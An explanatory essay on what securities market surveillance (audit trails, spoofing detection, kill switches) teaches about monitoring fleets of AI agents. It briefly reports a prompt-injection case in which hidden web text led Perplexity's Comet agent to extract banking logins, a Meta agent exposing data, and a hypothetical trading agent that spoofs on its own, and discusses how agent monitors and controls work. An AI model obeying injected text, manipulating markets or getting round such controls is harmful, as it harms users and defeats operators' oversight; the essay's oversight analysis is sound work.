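# What securities market surveillance teaches about monitoring fleets of fast autonomous agents

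## How automated markets work, and what AI agent fleets share with them

Market surveillance is the systematic search of trading records for manipulation and other rule-breaking. Exchanges, brokers and regulators use software for this because software now does most of the trading. They also use automatic controls that can block an order, stop a firm from trading, pause trading in a stock or temporarily close the whole market. Most of these controls exist because trading programs act too fast and too often for people to follow. Operators of AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves, face the same problem, and several writers have proposed that they borrow methods from the markets. How much they can borrow depends on the details of how a market works.

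### From investor to exchange

An investor wants 300 shares of a company that trades at around $20, so she types the order into her broker's app. Only members can send orders to an exchange, so hers goes through the broker, whose system checks that she has the money and that the order is within the broker's limits. The broker then chooses among the many places in the United States that could fill the order. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts 35 stock and options exchanges under its surveillance, and dealers also fill many orders privately, away from any exchange. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the private non-profit that supervises American brokers day to day. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees both FINRA and the exchanges.

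For each stock, an exchange's computers keep an order book, which is a list of every order still waiting, sorted by price and, at the same price, usually by time of arrival. Orders to buy are bids and orders to sell are offers. Say the highest bid is $20.00, and the lowest offers are 200 shares at $20.02 and 500 shares at $20.03. If the investor orders 300 shares at the best price available right now, she gets 200 at $20.02 and the other 100 at $20.03. The lowest offer has now risen by a cent. That is a small change, but other traders' programs receive the new price and may react to it. A much larger order would have used up the offers at many more prices.

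If she had set a limit of $20.00 instead, her order would have joined the back of the queue of bids at that price and waited for a seller. She could have canceled it before one came.

Most orders in automated markets are cancelled. Market makers are firms that post a bid and an offer in the same stock all day and try to earn the gap between the two. When the price moves, their old quotes are wrong and a faster trader will take advantage of them, so they cancel and replace quotes constantly. Many market makers are high-frequency trading firms, whose programs do this in millionths of a second. Quotes are replaced most heavily in options, which are contracts to buy or sell a stock at a set price by a set date, because one stock can have hundreds of them and a move in its price makes many of their quotes stale at once. SEC staff put the median at about 243.8 billion options quotes a day by March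 2025, up from 8.8 billion in January 2017, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). FINRA (2026) counted an average of 8.4 million options transactions a day in 2025, or roughly one for every 29,000 quotes. A search for misconduct therefore can't treat a cancelled order as suspicious in itself.

FINRA processed an average of 884.9 billion market events (such as orders, changes, cancellations and trades) a day in 2025, up from 716.0 billion in 2024 and 315.4 billion in 2020, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Spread over the six and a half hours of the regular trading session, the 2025 average comes to about 38 million events a second.

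The New York Stock Exchange had a peak day of 1.2 trillion messages in April 2025, according to its president, Lynn Martin, quoted in *AI trading is flooding Wall Street* (Roytburg, 2025). The exchange's owner, ICE (2026), reported only two days above a trillion in all of 2025, though some coverage, including PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading*, wrongly presented the peak as an everyday figure. Martin said the exchange has to check those messages for misconduct, and "We can't do that with a bunch of humans." Her conclusion also holds on an ordinary day.

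### Agents, tool calls and fleets

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an AI agent by a loop. A large language model plans the next step of a task, software around the model, which the study calls the harness, carries out the step, and the result goes back to the model as new input. ("Plans" means only that the model produces output that would count as planning if a person wrote it.) The step is usually a tool call, a structured request in which the model names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as a request to pay a supplier $400 or delete a file. An agent fleet is a large number of agents running at once, under one operator or many. An operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and answers for it.

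A tool call, like an order, is a separate message that has to pass through somebody's system before anything happens. The harness is in roughly the broker's position, and the bank, mail server or database at the far end is in roughly the exchange's. Each could serve as a chokepoint, a point that every action must pass through and where someone can record or block it.

Orders and tool calls are less alike in what they contain. An order has a handful of fields (which stock, buy or sell, how many, what price, whose account), and a computer can compare each with a limit. A tool call may contain an email, a contract or a page of code. Older trading programs also follow fixed rules. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with agents that change strategy as conditions change, and warns that this complicates the usual validation, since a firm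 may test one behaviour and get another in use. In remarks for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) likewise said that agents differ from earlier technology in making their own decisions.

There is far more time to check an AI agent's tool call than a securities order. On its trillion-message days, the New York Stock Exchange handled a message in a median of roughly 30 microseconds, Markets Media reported. An agent's model has to generate text before each action, which takes from a fraction of a second to several minutes, and one second is more than 30,000 times as long as that median. People still can't keep up, because agents carry out several steps almost at once and there may be thousands of agents. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, gives the example of an agent that compares products, accepts the terms and pays almost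 simultaneously, which its user may find hard to follow.

It is hard to say how many agents are running because no public body collects their actions the way FINRA collects market events. Surveys instead give the share of firms using them. Seers (2026) reported that 52% of finance firms in a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey were already using agentic AI. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that firms in trading mostly confine autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks, though she thought that could change quickly. The New York Stock Exchange itself uses agents it built to review companies' proxy filings and classify news, according to American Banker's *How the New York Stock Exchange deploys Anthropic's Claude*.

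It also matters who is in charge of a fleet. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations under an agreed set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no governing authority. A stock market is a mature version of the second case, with the important addition of a state that punishes rule-breakers. A company running its own fleet has, if anything, more power over it than an exchange has over its members. On the open internet nobody can expel an agent, so controls that depend on membership look hardest to reproduce there.

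### Three ways to fail

Market controls deal with three rather different kinds of trouble.

- **Manipulation** is deliberate. In spoofing, for example, a trader places large buy orders that he intends to cancel, others take them for real demand and bid the price up, and he sells to them.
- **Malfunction** is one broken program, such as a faulty update that makes a broker's system send orders nobody wanted, as at Knight Capital in 2012.
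- **Cascade** is many programs reacting to one another: selling by one lowers the price, and the lower price sets off selling by the next. The usual example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which US stocks temporarily lost nearly $1 trillion in value, by the figure of the advocacy group Better Markets (2026).

AI agents could cause similar problems. An agent with a sales target could post sham bids to make a product look popular. A bug could make an agent refund the same customer four hundred times. Pricing agents at rival shops could keep cutting prices in response to each other until every shop sells at a loss.

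The differences matter because a control that works on one kind of trouble may do nothing about another. Knight Capital's problem had a single source that somebody could switch off, but the shops' pricing agents have no such source, and each may be doing exactly what its operator asked. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that some agent failures arise between organisations, where no single organisation's controls can reach them. Manipulation law assumes someone who intends to mislead the market, as Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk (2026), has argued, and agentic AI threatens that assumption. If an agent starts spoofing on its own while pursuing a profit target, it is unclear whose intent a court should look for.

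### Before, during and after

The controls also differ in when they act.

| When | Control | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Pre-trade control | Checks each order automatically and rejects it if, say, it is too large |
| Before | Price band | Keeps a stock from trading outside a range around its recent average price |
| During | Kill switch | Stops one participant's orders at once and usually cancels those still waiting |
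| During | Trading pause | Stops trading in one stock, usually for five minutes |
| During | Market-wide halt | Stops all US stock trading after a large fall in the S&P 500 index |
| After | Audit trail | Preserves a time-stamped record of every order, change, cancellation and trade, and of who placed it |
| After | Market surveillance | Searches the record and passes suspicious cases on for review |
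| After | Trade cancellation | Undoes trades at clearly mistaken prices |

Sorting the controls by timing is a little rough, since firms, for instance, write the audit trail while they trade but regulators mostly use it later. Still, timing explains much of how the controls are designed. A check that delays every order has to finish in microseconds, so it does simple arithmetic. An investigator working from the record can take months and consider context, but by then the money has moved.

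For AI agents, the balance should probably shift towards the early checks. An exchange can cancel a bad trade because the trade is an entry in records that the exchange and its members control, but nobody can undo the leak of a password. And since an agent takes seconds to act where a trading program takes microseconds, its operator has time to run a more elaborate check before each action than any broker could.

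### Who has made the comparison

The Bank of England, concerned with financial stability, is considering market-wide circuit breakers for faulty AI models, and researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed similar ones for markets made up of agents. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, suggests that financial infrastructure itself could be used to monitor and control agents, because any agent that buys things has to use it. Denton argues that such chokepoints are practical, work at scale and are reversible. They would do little about an agent whose harmful actions involve no payment.

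*The Blueprint Already Exists*, a newsletter essay by ssavitt, treats market institutions as a model for holding AI agents to account. In this scheme, surveillance is the monitoring layer and the clearing house is the authorisation gate. A clearing house steps between buyer and seller and becomes the counterparty to both, so when a firm fails or the parties dispute a trade, nobody has to trace responsibility through a string of private deals. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly discusses more broadly what other industries can learn about AI from the computerisation of Wall Street.

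The most direct comparison is *High Frequency Trading and Lessons for Agentic AI*, a May 2026 post by Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer of Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud. The post matches the controls of high-frequency trading with deterministic guardrails and automated risk management for agents, according to the summary in o16g's *Agent Infrastructure* (2026), a digest for software engineers. A deterministic guardrail is a check that always gives the same answer to the same input, unlike a second AI model that judges the first. The digest recommends that engineers adopt real-time limits, kill switches and audit trails in particular. In an agent fleet, these might be a cap on hourly spending, a command that revokes an agent's credentials, and a log of every tool call.

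That is a sensible list for one company with one fleet. A trading firm can install all three on its own systems without permission. But the controls that markets use against cascades, price bands and market-wide halts, work only if an exchange or regulator imposes them on everyone. Agents that belong to many operators would need some equivalent, and it is much less obvious who would run it.

### Four questions for each control

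Whether a market control would also work for a fleet of AI agents depends on what it measures, where someone enforces it, how fast it acts, and how much harm it does when it triggers by mistake.

A broker's limit on order size does well on all of them. It checks a number, and the broker enforces it in a system that the order has to pass through and the customer can't switch off. It acts before the trade, in microseconds, and if it blocks a legitimate order, the customer loses some time and perhaps a slightly better price. A $1,000 cap on an agent's payments does about as well if the bank enforces it. If the cap exists only in the agent's own harness, it depends on the operator's care and on the agent being unable to change the harness.

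Now suppose the operator wants to block harmful emails. No field in the message shows whether it is harmful, so a person or another AI model has to judge. A person is too slow for a large fleet, and a model will sometimes be wrong. If the model wrongly stops one in a hundred harmless emails, a fleet that sends 100,000 of them a day will have 1,000 a day waiting for someone to release them.

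## Recording every action and tying it to an owner

A broker can check whether an order is too large by looking at that order alone, but an investigator who wants to find out afterwards whether somebody was spoofing needs all the orders that person placed and cancelled, perhaps through three brokers and on six exchanges. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects those records in one database for stocks and listed options in the United States. The exchanges and FINRA own it jointly, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it.

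### Putting an order back together

Exchanges and brokers both report to the Consolidated Audit Trail when an order arrives, when someone passes it on, changes it or cancels it, and when it trades. If one broker hands an order to another, both have to report the handover. Trading firms have asked the SEC to drop some of this double reporting because it costs them money. But if one party leaves something out, the other's report will usually show it.

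Each report includes a time, and brokers have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, or within a second for orders they handle by hand. In November 2026 the SEC proposed putting those tolerances into a federal rule and making firms check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). At the average rate for 2025, nearly two million market events happen in 50 milliseconds, so timestamps often can't show which of two brokers acted first, let alone which reports belong to the same order.

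The CAT therefore joins reports by identifier. Say an investor orders 1,000 shares from broker A, which passes the order to a larger broker, B. Broker B sends 600 shares to exchange X and 400 to exchange Y. X fills its part completely, but Y finds sellers for only 300, and B cancels the rest. In simplified form, with invented identifiers, the CAT receives these reports:

| Reported by | Event | Identifiers |
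|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives an order for 1,000 shares from account F17 | A1 |
| Broker A | Sends the order to broker B | A1, R1 |
| Broker B | Receives the order from broker A | R1, B1 |
| Broker B | Sends 600 shares to exchange X | B1, R2 |
| Broker B | Sends 400 shares to exchange Y | B1, R3 |
| Exchange X | Receives 600 shares from broker B | R2, X1 |
| Exchange Y | Receives 400 shares from broker B | R3, Y1 |
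| Exchange X | Trades 600 shares | X1 |
| Exchange Y | Trades 300 shares | Y1 |
| Exchange Y | Cancels 100 shares at broker B's request | Y1 |

R1 appears in the reports of both brokers, so A1 and B1 must be the same order. R2 and R3 tie B1 to what happened on the two exchanges. The CAT's plan calls these links a daisy chain. The CAT's software follows them and gives all ten events a single order ID. If broker B had typed R8 instead of R3, exchange Y's three reports could not be linked to an owner until somebody corrected the mistake.

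Correcting and linking the reports takes days. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade, hear about errors by noon, and have until the third day to send corrections. Regulators can look at the raw reports starting on the second day and get the corrected, linked data on the sixth.

An investigator still has to find out who is behind account F17. Broker A chose that label, and if the investor has an account at another broker, it will have a different one there. So each broker also transforms her social security number and sends only the result to an isolated part of the CAT, which transforms it again to produce her CAT customer ID. Because every broker starts with the same number, she has the same ID at all of them, and an investigator can follow her trading across brokers without knowing her name. This works less well for foreigners, who may have two IDs because they used a passport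 at one broker and a different document at another.

To learn the name, the investigator has to ask the broker, usually through an older request system called the electronic blue sheets, which gives firms ten business days to answer. The blue sheets contain neither the CAT's customer ID nor the broker's account label. The SEC is considering a replacement that would include them.

### What regulators could not see before

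Before the CAT, regulators relied heavily on those blue sheets, which list only completed trades. A spoofer's decoy orders are not meant to trade, so the blue sheets leave out the most important evidence of spoofing.

Regulators had some order records. A 1996 settlement forced FINRA's predecessor to build an audit trail for Nasdaq stocks, which later grew to cover all listed stocks, and a settlement in 2000 required one for options. But these were separate systems with different formats, and sometimes two of them shared no field precise enough to match an order in one with its continuation in the other. An investigator could see parts of what a trader had done on several exchanges and still be unable to prove that they belonged to one strategy.

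Better Markets calls the Flash Crash of May 2010 the impetus for the CAT. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish their account of one afternoon's trading. The SEC ordered the exchanges to build a consolidated trail in 2012 and approved their plan in 2016. The exchanges declared it fully implemented in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. This delay is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to set up a shared record of AI agents after the first big accident.

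### Cost, privacy and the courts

The 2016 plan assumed the CAT would take in 58 billion records a day. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. FINRA's own count for that year is somewhat higher. The SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

Later budgets are smaller. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) put expenses at $156.4 million, which at 2024 volumes is about a dollar per million events. That figure excludes what brokers spend preparing their reports. Part of the saving comes from storing less data, since the exchanges may now delete market makers' options quotes after six months and everything else after three years. An investigator who starts a year late will still find the options trades but may not find the market makers' quotes from the same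 time.

Who should pay has been in dispute for years. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding model, mainly because the agency hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. CAT LLC, the exchanges' joint company, then budgeted no revenue for 2026 and projected that its $119 million reserve would run out by the end of the third quarter. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year stopgap that splits the CAT charge on each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The American Securities Association, a trade group, and others went back to the same court within days.

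The association's other complaint is about privacy. Its president called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (quoted in Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*). The association has also argued that the CAT's collection of personal details violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The SEC has largely given way on the data. It let the exchanges stop collecting social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025, and in January 2026 it approved removing the remaining names, including those already in the database. A separate class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT. In February 2026 the court extended a pause in that case until mid-July.

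On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. It would repeal Rule 613, which requires the exchanges to run the system, and have exchanges and brokers report much the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor under a new Rule 17a-26. Congress would fund the system from the federal budget. Legis1 lists FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel among those who had supported public funding. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the exchanges remain responsible for the CAT until the SEC adopts a final rule.

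The CAT's technical design has held up best. The disputes have been over who pays, who controls the system and how much it reveals about ordinary people, and a shared log of AI agents would face all of them.

### Europe also records the algorithm

The European Union has no central database of orders. Under its MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, each trading venue keeps its own order records for at least five years and gives them to national regulators on request. This makes it harder to follow a trader across venues. But the European clock rules are stricter. A high-frequency firm's clock may be off by no more than 100 microseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for American brokers.

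Unlike the CAT's standard description of an order, European records also identify the person or algorithm within the firm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The firm gives each algorithm an identifier, which must be unique to one set of program code or one trading strategy and must stay the same on every market. If a firm runs fifty algorithms and one starts behaving oddly, the regulator can pick out that algorithm's orders without first asking the firm.

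For a fleet of AI agents, an investigator would want equivalents of both the American customer ID, which identifies who is responsible for an action, and the European code, which identifies the program that needs fixing.

### JPMorgan's missing venues

Incomplete records are dangerous because surveillance software raises no alerts about orders it never receives. An absence of alerts could mean that the traders are honest or that the data feed is broken.

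In 2024, three US regulators fined JPMorgan a total of about $448 million for gaps in its monitoring of trading. In March, the Federal Reserve fined the bank about $98.2 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined it $250 million. The Comptroller's office found that JPMorgan had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues around the world. In May, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the futures regulator, imposed another $200 million but credited half of it against the earlier fines. JPMorgan said that it had found the problem itself and had discovered no employee misconduct or harm to clients.

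The largest gap was on a single venue and consisted mostly of orders from clients that traded through JPMorgan's own access to the exchange. These orders went out under the bank's name, much as many AI agents act on one party's instructions under another party's name.

The bank can easily find a gap like this by comparing the number of orders the exchange received from it with the number in its surveillance system. An operator of AI agents could do the same by comparing the payments in its log with those on its bank statement. Any payment that appears only on the statement came from an agent or person the log doesn't cover.

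### Naming an agent

Within one company, recording what agents do is mostly a solved problem. Every tool call goes through the harness, which can store the call, its inputs, the result, the time and the name of the agent. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists more than a dozen commercial products for this kind of monitoring. Companies can also give agents identifiers. For example, Microsoft introduced a service in 2025 that gives agents entries in a company's directory, much like those for employees.

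There is much less shared record-keeping between companies. Suppose an agent buys a laptop from an online shop. The operator has the harness's log, the model's provider may have the text sent to and from the model, the shop has the order, and the bank has the payment. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) observes that these parties don't share their data, and calls for a common format that would show which model ran, which tools it used and what data it touched. Reid and colleagues count agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure. American stock regulators were in roughly the same position in 2010, with several partial records and no reliable way to join them.

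An agent's identifier is also harder to define than a trading algorithm's. A trading algorithm is code, and the firm can assign a new number if the code changes. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, and the provider may update the model while the operator changes nothing. A useful identifier would have to specify the exact version of each. Even then, two runs of the same agent can differ because they read different web pages, so each run probably needs its own number.

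Shared accounts make it harder to trace an action to the agent that took it. Suppose forty agents log in to a supplier's website with the same company password, and one of them orders 500 unwanted printers. The supplier sees only one customer. It can suspend the account, which also stops the other thirty-nine agents, or leave it open and risk another bad order. The operator can identify the agent responsible only if its own log records which agent took each action and the agents can't edit that log. Separate credentials for each agent would fix most of the problem, and an operator can issue them without anyone else's agreement.

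### When one agent hires another

Delegation between agents is the closest parallel to an order passing between brokers. Suppose a company's agent asks a travel firm's agent to arrange a trip, and the travel firm's agent uses a third firm's booking agent, which pays for a non-refundable room in the wrong city. The hotel's records show only the third firm. To trace the mistake back the way the CAT's daisy chain traces orders, each harness would have to attach the identifier it received to the request it sends on, and both sides of every handover would have to log it.

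Some of the technical pieces already exist. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, lets a digital credential name the person whose authority an agent is using, the agent itself, and any earlier agents in the chain. But a service isn't supposed to consider those earlier agents when it decides whether to allow an action, and the standard doesn't require anyone to keep the credential afterwards. Brokers report their handovers because they can lose their licence if they don't. On the open internet, if a single firm in the chain keeps no log, an action can't be traced back past that firm.

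Agents' work is also harder to link than orders are. When a broker splits an order for 1,000 shares into 600 and 400, an investigator can add up the parts to check that none is missing. An agent may use three requests and a spreadsheet to write one email, and if the log omits one of those four sources, there is no total that would reveal the gap. The harness should at least pass the identifiers along in a separate field. If they are part of the text, the model may drop them or copy a false one from a page it has read.

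Even a perfect chain from action to owner can lead to the wrong culprit. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a 2025 case in which hidden text on a web page directed Perplexity's agent, Comet, to a user's banking site to extract the login details. A log of tool calls would correctly show that the user's agent did this on the user's account, but it wouldn't show why unless it also included the page. Records for agents therefore have to cover inputs as well as actions, which makes them much larger and much more private than a list of orders.

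Srikumar and Nguyen doubt that companies can afford to log everything, and suggest that they record less detail and watch high-stakes agents more closely. They note that network security teams often keep only one in a thousand data packets. Sampling at that rate can reveal that something is going on, but it is a poor way to establish who did it, since 999 actions in a thousand would not be tied to an owner. A better compromise is to record every tool call that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message, and to sample or soon delete the rest. The exchanges did something similar when they cut the storage of options quotes to six months. The savings may shrink as agents make more of these calls. By Srikumar and Nguyen's figures, tools that edit files, run code or make transactions rose from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February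 2026.

The CAT's treatment of names seems worth copying almost unchanged. A shop or bank could see a lasting identifier for each agent's operator, while a registrar would keep the operator's name and release it to an investigator with a specific reason to ask. The CAT's reporting deadlines, however, are too slow for agents. In March 2026, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Under the CAT's deadlines, the first report would not have been due until the next morning.

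## Detecting manipulation in the record

With a complete audit trail, an investigator can see who placed and cancelled every order. But nearly all of those orders are lawful, and surveillance software has to use little more than prices, sizes and times to find the few that aren't.

### What manipulators do

Layering is a form of spoofing in which the trader spreads the orders he intends to cancel across several prices, so that one whole side of the order book looks crowded.

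A wash trader buys from himself, usually through two accounts, or from a partner who has agreed to reverse the trade later. Ownership doesn't really change, but the stock looks more actively traded than it is. Marking the close means trading in the last moments of the session to move the closing price, which funds use to value what they own. A fund with a million shares might buy 2,000 more in the final ten seconds and raise the close from $20.00 to $20.10. On paper, that adds $100,000 to the value of its holding.

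Susan Tibbs, the head of FINRA's market manipulation group, said in the FINRA podcast episode *Deep Learning* (2022) that her group targets all of these. She also named mini-manipulation, in which a trader briefly moves a stock's price to profit from options on it.

Honest trading can resemble manipulation. Index funds trade heavily at the close because their investors expect the closing price, and two programs at a large firm sometimes trade with each other by accident.

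### A fifth of a second of spoofing

Suppose the highest bid for a stock is $20.00, and the lowest offers are 200 shares at $20.02 and 500 at $20.03. A trader owns 500 shares. He could sell them immediately for $20.00 each, but he wants $20.04.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | He offers his 500 shares at $20.04 |
| 10 milliseconds | He bids for 9,000 shares at $20.01, when everyone else's bids near that price add up to 600 |
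| 10 to 200 milliseconds | Other traders' programs react to the apparent demand. Some buy the 700 cheaper shares, and others raise their bids |
| 210 milliseconds | A program buys his 500 shares at $20.04 |
| 215 milliseconds | He cancels the bid for 9,000 |

He has made $20 more than he would have by selling at once. If he then reverses the trick, with a small real bid and a large false offer, he can buy the shares back at around $20.00 and start again. A program can do this a thousand times a day. The people who paid $20.03 or $20.04 because of demand that didn't exist lose money.

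The trader takes a risk because the large bid is a real order. If other traders had sold to him before he cancelled it, he could have paid about $180,000 for 9,000 shares he didn't want. Spoofers cancel quickly to reduce this risk.

### Why a market maker can look the same

Suppose an honest market maker has sold more shares than she has bought and needs to restock. She bids for 3,000 shares at $20.00 and offers 500 at $20.04. A program buys the 500. Her software recalculates both prices after every trade, so it cancels the large bid and posts a new one at $20.01.

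A detector might compute the following measures for the two of them (the figures are invented):

| Measure | Spoofer | Market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the large order compared with the small one | 18 times | 6 times |
| Time from the small trade to the cancellation | 5 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| How long the large order lasted | 205 milliseconds | 150 milliseconds |
| Share of all the shares ordered that day that the trader cancelled | 95% | 98% |
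| Share of large orders that traded at least in part | 0.1% | 4% |
| What follows the cancellation | No new bid | A new bid at a new price |

On some of these measures the market maker looks more suspicious than the spoofer. A rule that flags anyone who cancels a large order within half a second of a small trade on the other side would catch the spoofer, but it might also flag the market maker nearly every time she traded. Requiring the large order to be at least ten times the size of the small one would clear her, but it would also miss a spoofer who used a decoy of 4,000 shares.

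The last two rows separate them better, though the share of large orders that trade is informative only over many episodes. One cancelled bid proves little, but several thousand large bids that almost never trade, alongside small offers that often do, are hard to explain as market making. The detector needs the linked record to count these orders.

Other online systems could use similar arithmetic if their agents' actions are about as structured as orders. Suppose a hotel's agent reserves forty rooms at the hotel next door, waits for the guests that hotel turns away, and cancels just before the free-cancellation deadline. The second hotel's booking system can measure the size of the reservation, the customer's past cancellation rate and the time left before the deadline. A tour company that cancels because its group fell through will look similar at first, but its record over ten bookings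 will probably look different.

### From alert to investigation

Regulators keep a set of patterns, each listing the conditions for one type of misconduct, and use software to check the linked record against them. FINRA has dozens of these patterns. When trading meets a pattern's conditions, the software produces an alert. An analyst looks at the orders around it, the news that day and the trader's usual behaviour, and either closes the alert or passes it to investigators, who can demand documents and question people. If the evidence holds up, enforcement lawyers take over.

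Most detection work happens long after the trade. The Consolidated Audit Trail delivers corrected and linked data on the sixth day, so a search that depends on it can't finish sooner. The search takes only computer time. Analysts then review the resulting alerts with no fixed deadline, and the wait depends mostly on the length of the queue. Investigators may then wait ten business days for a broker to give them a customer's name, and a full investigation can take months or years. An exchange can monitor trading live, but only on its own order book.

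Such delays are tolerable in a market because the threat of a fine or prison deters people even if the punishment would come years later. An AI agent has no career or savings to lose, so the deterrent has to work through its operator.

### FINRA's move to deep learning

The weakness of hand-written patterns is that somebody has to think of the conditions in advance. C.K. Chow, who led FINRA's market surveillance data scientists, called the approach rigid and of limited use when markets are volatile or traders behave in new ways. By January 2022, his team and Tibbs's had replaced 11 of the rule-based patterns with eight deep learning models. FINRA was then processing over 200 billion market events a day, though an older FINRA podcast page gave roughly 60 billion.

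A deep learning model is a network of simple calculations with very many adjustable weights. Developers show it examples that people have labelled as suspicious or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's answers mostly match the labels, without anyone writing down what makes trading suspicious. Chow compared the task to image recognition. If an analyst could see from a chart why trading was suspicious, a model should be able to learn to do so too. The team therefore spent much of its time on the charts, which the analysts also use.

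FINRA had many confirmed examples of some kinds of manipulation but few of others, so its data scientists had to search for more examples of the rare kinds or construct them. Chow admitted that the first version of every model was imperfect, but he expected the models to improve as analysts labelled more cases.

Testing also became harder. A tester can read the code of a rule-based pattern and confirm that it checks what the rule requires, but a network has no conditions to read, so the tester can only try it on cases and keep watching the results. The team had trained its models on older data because firms were still working out how to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail. When the team switched the models to the new data, their output changed and they had to be tuned again, even though the new data was better. An operator who changes the format of an agent fleet's logs should also expect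 to retune the models that monitor them.

Analysts still reviewed everything the models produced. If they saw the wrong cases coming up, they met with the data scientists, who added or removed examples and retrained the model by hand. Tibbs said retraining could be quick but that she didn't believe FINRA would ever automate it. The new models did make tips easier to use. When an exchange reported something odd, the team could add it to the training examples instead of working out which rule to rewrite.

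Tibbs and Chow described the models as more flexible and efficient, but gave no figures for how much manipulation the models caught or how many of their alerts were correct. The episode is good evidence that a regulator can run learned detectors at this scale, but it does little to show that they work better than the rules they replaced.

In 2026 regulators are applying AI to more than order data. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies use it to monitor exposures and communications. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is considering AI agents that would help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, according to *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* (EconoTimes, 2026). The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, would leave difficult judgments to human specialists, much as FINRA did in 2022.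 Trading firms are also under pressure to improve surveillance. *Trading desks urged to bolster cross-market surveillance* (Haque, 2026) pointed to AI as a way to follow abuse across instruments and venues, which a rule written for a single order book does little to detect.

### Proving intent

A detector can identify orders that look like spoofing, but to convict the trader, a prosecutor has to show what the trader intended. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing a specific offence in the futures markets, defining it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. For stocks, prosecutors rely on older, more general bans on manipulation and fraud.

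In November 2015, Michael Coscia, a high-frequency futures trader, became the first person convicted by a jury under the new provision. Steven McNamara wrote on Columbia Law School's blog that the trial was among the most closely watched in finance in recent years. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2017, and its opinion describes the evidence.

Part of the evidence against Coscia was statistical. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The design of his software was more damaging. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually some milliseconds, or as soon as the small order had traded completely. It also cancelled them if any part of a large order traded, even though a trader who really wanted to buy a large amount would be pleased to get the first part of it. The programmer he had hired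 testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act as a decoy.

Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they lasted, and that other high-frequency traders also cancel most of their orders. The court answered that an honest trader places an order willing to see it filled and cancels if something changes, while a spoofer never wants it filled. That distinction is right, but it depends on the trader's intent when he placed the order, which no audit trail records. To show Coscia's intent, the prosecutors relied on the program and the man who wrote it.

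The case against Coscia also took a long time. He traded this way for about ten weeks in 2011 and made around $1.4 million. Regulators fined him in 2013, prosecutors charged him in 2014, and the verdict came four years after the trades.

Investigators of an AI agent might have no such programmer to question. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical small firm that tells its trading agent to maximise returns and obey the securities laws. Without the firm's knowledge, the agent's training material includes a version of the US Code from before 2010, when the ban on spoofing was not yet explicit. The agent then spoofs, although nobody at the firm wanted it to.

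American law hasn't settled how rules about intent apply to autonomous systems. The futures regulator reminded firms in December 2024 that existing requirements apply to their use of AI, but LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that it didn't address this question. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joe Hall of Davis Polk asks what could replace proof of a guilty mind if no person is behind a financial crime.

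Operators have an easier problem than prosecutors because a company can switch off its agent without proving that the agent intended anything. It can also forbid the behaviour, for instance by capping the share of reservations an agent may cancel. Intent matters again once somebody outside the company seeks damages or a conviction.

### Reading what an agent writes

Like FINRA, developers of agent monitors are short of labelled examples, because there are few confirmed cases of serious misconduct by agents and most belong to companies that have reasons not to share them. Developers can stage misconduct by giving an agent a test task with a temptation in it, much as FINRA's data scientists constructed examples of rare manipulation. But a detector trained on staged cases may learn to recognise the test rather than the misconduct. Agents' behaviour can also change more abruptly than a market's,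 since a provider can replace the model behind thousands of agents in a day. Developers who relied on FINRA's schedule of meetings and manual retraining would struggle to keep up.

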